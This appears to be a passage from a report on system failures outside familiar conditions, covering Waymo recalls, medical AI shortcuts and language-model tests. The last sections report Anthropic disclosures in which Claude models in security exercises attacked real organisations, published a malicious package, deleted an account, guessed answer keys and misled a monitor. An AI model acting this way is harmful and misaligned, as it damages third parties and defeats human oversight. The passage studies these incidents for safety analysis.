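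The regulator's finding shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards may have been much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the update and 30 in the 40 weeks after, 60 percent would have come after it, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 0.75. To judge the update, the regulator needs the dates of the incidents and some measure of how often the cars met school buses. It also needs the causes, since a software update would not have corrected the remote worker's answer.

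### Closed lanes and hand signals

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began to drive into closed freeway lanes. On 11 and 19 April they drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. The second resembles the school-bus fault, since in both a reasonable rule took priority in a situation where it should not have. (Another notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop.)

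Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were holding back traffic on a freeway.

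California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman calls the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and points out that the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

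Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, because some cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had already updated the software to address this. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, the figure from the earlier construction-zone recall.

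A police officer's wave or a row of cones temporarily cancels the usual meaning of a green light or a painted lane. Human drivers are familiar with both, and after years of driving they were almost certainly not new to Waymo, but each junction or closure looks a little different. The repeated incidents suggest that the June update did not cover enough of those differences.

### Crash rates

A list of incidents can make a system look dangerous even if it is safer than the alternative. In September 2026, according to Rivers, Waymo said its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, according to Axios, the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, a reduction of about 92 percent. If these figures are even roughly right, replacing a human driver with a Waymo car would usually make the same trip safer.

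Waymo ran both comparisons, so it chose the method and the human drivers to compare with. That choice matters because its cars work only in certain places and conditions (their operational design domain). A fair comparison needs human crashes from the same kinds of road in the same cities. It also has to allow for minor human crashes that nobody reports, though serious crashes are less likely to go unreported. The results reflect the whole service, including its remote workers, not just the software.

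Serious crashes are also rare, which makes the figures uncertain. If Waymo's cars had 5 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, the estimated reduction would be 95 percent, but chance alone would leave a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 88 to 98 percent.

Death rates take even longer to measure. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. The rate on American roads is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. That would take more than two years at the two million miles a week that NHTSA recorded in October 2025. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and a single release caused the school-bus problem.

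An average crash rate, like an average test score, can also hide what happens in rare situations such as construction zones. It excludes closed-lane incidents without a collision and cases where a car passes a school bus and hits nobody, however close it came.

Human drivers' errors are largely independent, but Waymo's cars share their software, and on 18 May seven of them made much the same mistake at the construction works in the Bay Area. A fleet's average safety over many months can be excellent even if the whole fleet is unsafe in one place on a few nights. An advantage of shared software is that Waymo could update every car within two weeks.

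For the school buses, the useful rate would be illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's 12 citations over about seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but few of those miles were near a school bus, and many illegal passes lead to no citation. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall notice does not give the figure. On the Austin street in January, one Waymo car and five human drivers passed the bus, but one morning on one street is too little data to show which group does so more often per encounter.

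### Counting failures and judging them afterwards

Accident reports cannot establish how often a system fails, because investigators start with failures and seldom count the occasions when the same system worked. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before its first accident, but another clinic's accident rate could be very different, because the danger depended on how fast operators typed and how often they made corrections.

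The number of failures is also often unknown. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA heard of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. The FDA learned of the blown fuses in Chicago only because Borger investigated after the Tyler accidents. Investigators therefore mostly see failures that did visible harm, and faults that an interlock repeatedly caught may go unrecorded.

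A report also makes the assumption that caused the accident look more obvious than it was. Readers of the Ariane report learn about one unprotected number already knowing that it will destroy the rocket. The engineers had to consider seven numbers, in a program full of other assumptions, and leaving two others unprotected caused no trouble on the flight. Waymo's rule about not blocking buses likewise had not caused this problem until another part of the software changed. A reviewer who had objected to every such assumption beforehand would have been wrong about most of them.

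A fairer way to judge the designers is by the warnings that came before the accident. AECL does badly by that standard. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and in November the Canadian regulator asked for one. AECL did not install it, and the overdoses in Yakima and Tyler followed. Waymo's freeway incidents in autumn also had a clear precedent in the 13 incursions that spring. The Ariane 5 inquiry found no comparable accident that should have alerted the engineers, but they had the new rocket's flight path and could have run the old software on it before launch.

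## Studies of medical prediction systems moved to new hospitals

Hospitals keep records of every patient, so researchers can count a medical system's successes as well as its failures, which accident investigators can seldom do. In an *external validation*, researchers take a system built from some hospitals' records and test it on patients from another hospital. They usually report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

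### X-rays that revealed the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at the NIH. A network trained on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at the site where its training X-rays were taken.

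A network trained on both hospitals' pictures was hardly better at finding pneumonia within either hospital than the networks trained there. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. It seemed much better on a mixture of new pictures from the two, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC in Indiana was 0.815.

The mixed test was easier because 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. Roughly nine-tenths of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and four-fifths of the others came from the NIH. Using only the hospital to rank patients, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861.

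A network could easily follow such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

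To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built training sets that differed only in those rates. With 5 percent pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the two familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia, so the figures there are rough and the fall could be partly chance, but the resulting gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers could identify the broken assumption more clearly than in most field studies because they could change the suspected cause and train again.

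Building a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily help. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. Only afterwards, when they looked at the images, did the researchers discover that the two departments used different makers' scanners and that the emergency department's files had their colours inverted.

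### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with great accuracy. These groups had often taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network with 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from scientific articles, and over 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. They trained another on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected the positive and negative X-rays to be more alike. Both networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on each other's.

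The researchers then edited individual X-rays. Replacing the left-right marker in an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 with one from a positive X-ray raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the estimate sharply. Random patches of the same size had much less effect. The markers and shoulders were shortcuts, like the colour of the trays in the cracked-bolt example.

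DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both collections, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy on the new collection for the wrong reason. From several experiments, they infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they did not measure this share directly. They also tested imitations of published models, not systems in use at a hospital.

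Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse itself. The network would score well at any hospital, but it could miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

A model can lose accuracy even without moving to a new hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients scored 0.67 on another set from the same institution, collected over an overlapping but longer period.

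### The Epic sepsis alert at Michigan

Epic Systems makes the medical-records software used in more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a program to give early warning of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the program using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

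In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their hospital, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The program raised an alert in about 180 of every 1,000 stays, including about 22 with sepsis, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

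Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the program. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The program had flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. The researchersviewed this as only 7 percent of the 2,552 cases, while Epic presented it as 183 people who might have received help.

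The move to a new hospital does not account for the whole drop in AUC, because the Michigan team also measured performance differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as its onset. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

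The timing matters because the program's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order raises the patient's score, so the higher score reflects what the doctor already suspects. As with the chest tube, this pattern holds in most hospitals, so a test at another hospital can miss the problem unless researchers discard scores calculated after the order. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study in which another team found that the program could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

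Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The study's criticism therefore cannot have prompted the work. The company adopted an international definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing internal documents, reports that Epic also made the algorithm rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that each hospital train it on its own patients before use.

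### The new version at four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the researchers used one definition and one method throughout, this range is better evidence of differences between hospitals than the earlier contrast between Epic's figures and Michigan's. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, about what Epic had reported. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

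The table shows how much the new version still varied. For each site, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | Sepsis cases left out of the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 | 30.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 | 15.4 |
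| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25 | 9.8 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20 | 20.0 |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown that it was missing the rest. This is a calibration problem because the same score meant a different risk at each site, even though every site had already adjusted the program to its own past patients.

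The last column shows an assumption about when hospitals have blood count results. The program's first-hour scores are unreliable without those results, so Epic recommends ignoring such scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC of 0.82 does not cover them, and the program could not have given a reliable warning for any of them.

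Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan and Oregon contributed large referral centres, which see more complicated cases, and the researchers think that sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. As with the wheat fields in the laboratory tests, a lower score may therefore mean harder cases, not a program unsuited to the place. (An earlier study of the old version at nine hospitals had found something similar. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.)

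The study can't show how the new version would perform at a hospital that installed it without local training, because all four sites had trained it. Nor can it show how much of the improvement came from that training rather than from the new definition or the more flexible algorithm. These limits matter in practice because, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

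### What changes once the alerts are on

An alert in use can change the records that researchers later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with borderline signs, the patient may then meet the definition, and the alert would count as correct. The rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small, although the old alerts could already have been affecting the rate. The opposite error is also possible. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a case, so missing that patient would not count against the program.

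Outside events can change a system's behaviour within weeks. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a study of the old version's alerts before and during the first months of the pandemic. Alerts rose markedly at the 24 hospitals, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had fewer patients. The cause could be distribution shift, since the program had not been trained on COVID-19 cases. But some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis and a hospital that sends its healthier patients home is left with sicker ones. The extra alerts added to the staff's work whether or not they were correct.

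None of these figures shows whether patients lived longer. An Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 criticism by citing studies of the same program in use, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Those studies found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44 percent. (If 20 percent of patients had died before, about 12 percent would die after such a fall.) These results don't contradict the Michigan study, which tested predictions, not treatment.

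The best evidence for Epic's program is a randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who had usual care. A program that ranks patients only moderately well can still help if its alerts lead staff to check on patients earlier. Whether it helps depends on the staff, who may have no time to respond or may accept a wrong alert. A hospital where the program ranks patients worse and no pharmacist watches the alerts may not get the same benefit.

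*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) compares learning systems to drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work, and similar testing might justify relying on an opaque program. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that hospital studies often fail to identify which assumption broke, since a hospital can act on a measured loss of accuracy without knowing its cause. But the comparison is weaker when a program moves to a new hospital, because a tablet contains the same substance everywhere, while an alert depends on how quickly the local staff draw blood and what they write in the record.

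### Eye screening in Thailand

The sepsis alert always produced a score once it had enough data, but Google built a system that could decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. It checked photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness, and rejected any below a set quality standard. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it and interviewed them at eleven clinics in Thailand.

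Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed several weeks' worth of pictures at a time to a specialist, who typically replied in one to two weeks. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports waits of up to ten weeks. The system was meant to give a result in ten minutes and was about 90 percent accurate in the laboratory.

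In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and the trip was unnecessary, and some spent time retaking or editing the pictures. The system also had to send every picture over the internet. At one clinic with a slow connection, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and staff screened only ten in the first two hours.

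The designers had guarded against silent failure by making the system refuse blurred photographs. Without that check, it might have classified a damaged eye as healthy. But they misjudged how often the system would refuse and what would happen to patients afterwards. A patient who goes to the second appointment loses a day, but if someone with the disease doesn't go, the refusal can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

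Poor pictures are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes work at Temple University in Philadelphia, where photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A model trained mainly on pictures from eye clinics will receive more bad ones in primary care, where screening is most useful.

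The deep-learning approach could keep its accuracy outside the laboratory on the photographs it was able to read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study, which followed patients from the start, at primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The study covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7 percent accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. Staff referred 31.5 percent of the patients to a specialist, some of them because the photograph was unreadable or their eyesight was poor. Regional specialists also read every photograph to guard against the system's mistakes, so the trial did not test how patients would fare if the clinics relied on the system alone.

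## Tests and incident reports on language models and AI agents

Nobody can say with confidence which inputs are out-of-distribution for a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and then gets further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Google could compare a photograph from a Thai clinic with the pictures its eye-screening system had learned from. Such a comparison is rarely possible for a language model, because its developers collect much of the world's public text, rarely publish a full list of it and could not read it all.

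Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as changing a rule in a familiar task, asking questions that have no answer, building new games, or asking about events after training ended. None of these guarantees that the material is unfamiliar. The ARC Prize foundation, for example, keeps some of its puzzles private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in its written reasoning, although the test gave it only digits and didn't explain which colour each one stood for. The model was evidently familiar with this type of puzzle, even though the private puzzles were new to it. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this a new form of contamination.

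### Familiar tasks with something changed

Wu and colleagues took tasks that language models did well and changed one rule in each. In one of the tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023), the models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10. A column then carries over at nine, so 35 + 47 makes 83, not 82. The researchers also asked simple control questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, usually passed these checks. The models mostly beat chance on the changed tasks but did much worse than on the ordinary versions, so their skill seems to have depended partly on how often they had seen the usual rule. (Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the gap doesn't show that the models had no grasp of addition.)

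Mirzadeh and colleagues reworded school arithmetic problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Changing only the numbers often lowered a model's score, and adding one irrelevant remark lowered it much more, by up to 65 percent. In their best-known example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones.

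These results come from models several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A model that can do this is unlikely to struggle with base 9, although hard problems don't directly test whether an irrelevant remark would mislead it. The ARC puzzles are a closer successor to the altered-rule tasks because each puzzle has its own rule. In the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25 percent.

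### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, many of which have no definite answer. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as the speed in a question about how long a journey takes. Others contain a false premise, depend on out-of-date information or concern something nobody knows. The models often answered these questions when they should have said there was no definite answer.

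Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which had greatly improved results on hard problems, made abstention worse by 24 percent on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. A carefully written instruction to the model helped but did not solve the problem.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often did not say that a problem was unsolvable, even though their internal states distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones. This suggests that models' failure to abstain is partly due to what training rewards.

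Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make that argument in detail in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text. If the text gives someone's birthday at most once, no pattern separates the true date from a false one, and a model that always produces a date will sometimes be wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think it fails to do so because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

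Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on those 30 and about 76 if it guesses. Guessing also produces about 24 wrong answers, which the test doesn't penalize but which may harm a user.

A different scoring rule removes the advantage. The test could ask for an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess with a chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

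*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, each error costs 3 points. The model that guesses now scores 76 − 72 = 4, while the one that abstains still scores 70. The rule works only if the model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues want it in the established tests, because developers compete on those and could ignore a separate test of made-up answers.

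*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reviewed common benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives partial credit for uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" can score below a fair answer with small errors. According to the paper, the programs that grade answers during training may also reward confident answers even when they are wrong.

Training records from 2026 show signs of this incentive. The AI company Anthropic searched them for cases where a model's reasoning identified a constraint and then justified getting around it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened in 2 to 3 percent of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos 5. In about a sixth of those cases, the model was guessing the contents of the answer key. In one, it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6, its guess at what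 the key contained.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with them.

The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By summer GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The table shows later results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal.

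| Model | Standard setup (%) | Setup with the developer's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already been surprised by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that letting the model keep its reasoning raised the score substantially (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Some of the apparent inability to cope with unfamiliar games therefore came from losing earlier reasoning. The same may be true of other tests where models seem to fail because the material is new.

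With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It planned its moves using a shorthand it wrote for the objects and rules of each game. This is strong evidence that the best models can learn an unfamiliar system by experimenting with it. ARC Prize cautions that, unlike much of the real world, the games are small, always respond to a move in the same way and have a definite end.

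Smaller models are far behind, even if they do well on the older puzzles. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1 and 5.81 percent. Part of that gap may again come from the setup. But a buyer who took a good score on one kind of new puzzle as proof that a model can handle novelty in general could be badly wrong.

### Claude models on the real internet

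Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, built by an outside company, the model's task was to break into a fictional firm's computers and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

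Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, the company withdrew this explanation, which it had based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

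The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model correctly described the fictional firm's network as simulated, but it kept describing everything as simulated after it had reached the real internet. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software in isolation, installed the package. The model then got into one company's live database.

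Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. At one point it wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading such a package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

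Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised from the responses that the outside systems were real. They showed each response to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79 percent of the responses as real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 percent as real. It had described 72 percent as simulated and had not addressed the question for the other 27 percent.

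The second model, an unreleased research model of about the same ability, did investigate. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. It examined at length whether this was the real internet. The security certificates were genuine, but a public file store was missing and some replies came suspiciously fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, possibly with a false date. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

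The date in that record was June 2026. A model's training data end some time before people use the model, so it can treat a correct date as a mistake or a trick. In later tests, Anthropic found a model arguing that certificates dated 2026 must be false because the real year was 2025. That argument relied on the unstated assumption that no time had passed since training.

The other two models made a different error. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag, searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company and its users were real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. The model downloaded user data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise eight times, but another configuration error stopped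 the command from working. It then entered an outside organisation's system, which it took to be part of the exercise.

### Broken assumption or recklessness

The people who ran the exercises wrongly assumed that the computers were cut off from the internet. The models started with the same assumption because the instructions stated it. If that assumption fully explained the models' behavior, better evidence should have changed it.

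Anthropic's researchers checked this by replaying the records from chosen points with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. When the researchers stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by that route, though in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

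Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence, about whether its access was permitted. In replays it acted against the real company about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference, as expected, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the figure to about 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model always conceded that it had no permission, though it had not checked this on its own.

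The three models showed negligence and recklessness in different proportions. Opus 4.7 acted on a false assumption about permission that it could easily have questioned, which is a kind of negligence. Mythos 5 came closer to recklessness, because it often continued even after acknowledging that the harm might be real. The research model fell in between. It tested its assumption but misread the results in a way that let it continue, and it reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 percent of replays.

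Two further experiments suggest that the models persisted partly because they had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. When the research model could end the task without penalty, it always quit within four steps of finding its target gone. A working way to quit might have prevented that incident without any change to the model.

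Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Many of its training tasks use imitation websites, so the conclusion "this is a simulation" is usually correct there, and a model could learn to reach it whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also left out of Mythos 5's final training some tasks that had impossible goals and rewarded the model only for giving up. The company had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. This closely parallels Kalai and colleagues' argument, because training that gives no credit for stopping encourages a model to carry on.

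Anthropic's safety tests before release did not predict the incidents. None had combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Both newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the test, so these percentages may not carry over to real systems.

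The incidents also show how a false explanation can hide a failure. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over the record of Mythos 5's actions and reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

The four incidents don't establish a failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, but most of those records probably did not involve both an accidental internet connection and a task the model couldn't finish. Anthropic also did this analysis itself, though the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate, with access to the records and Anthropic's employees.

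### New problems and checkable answers

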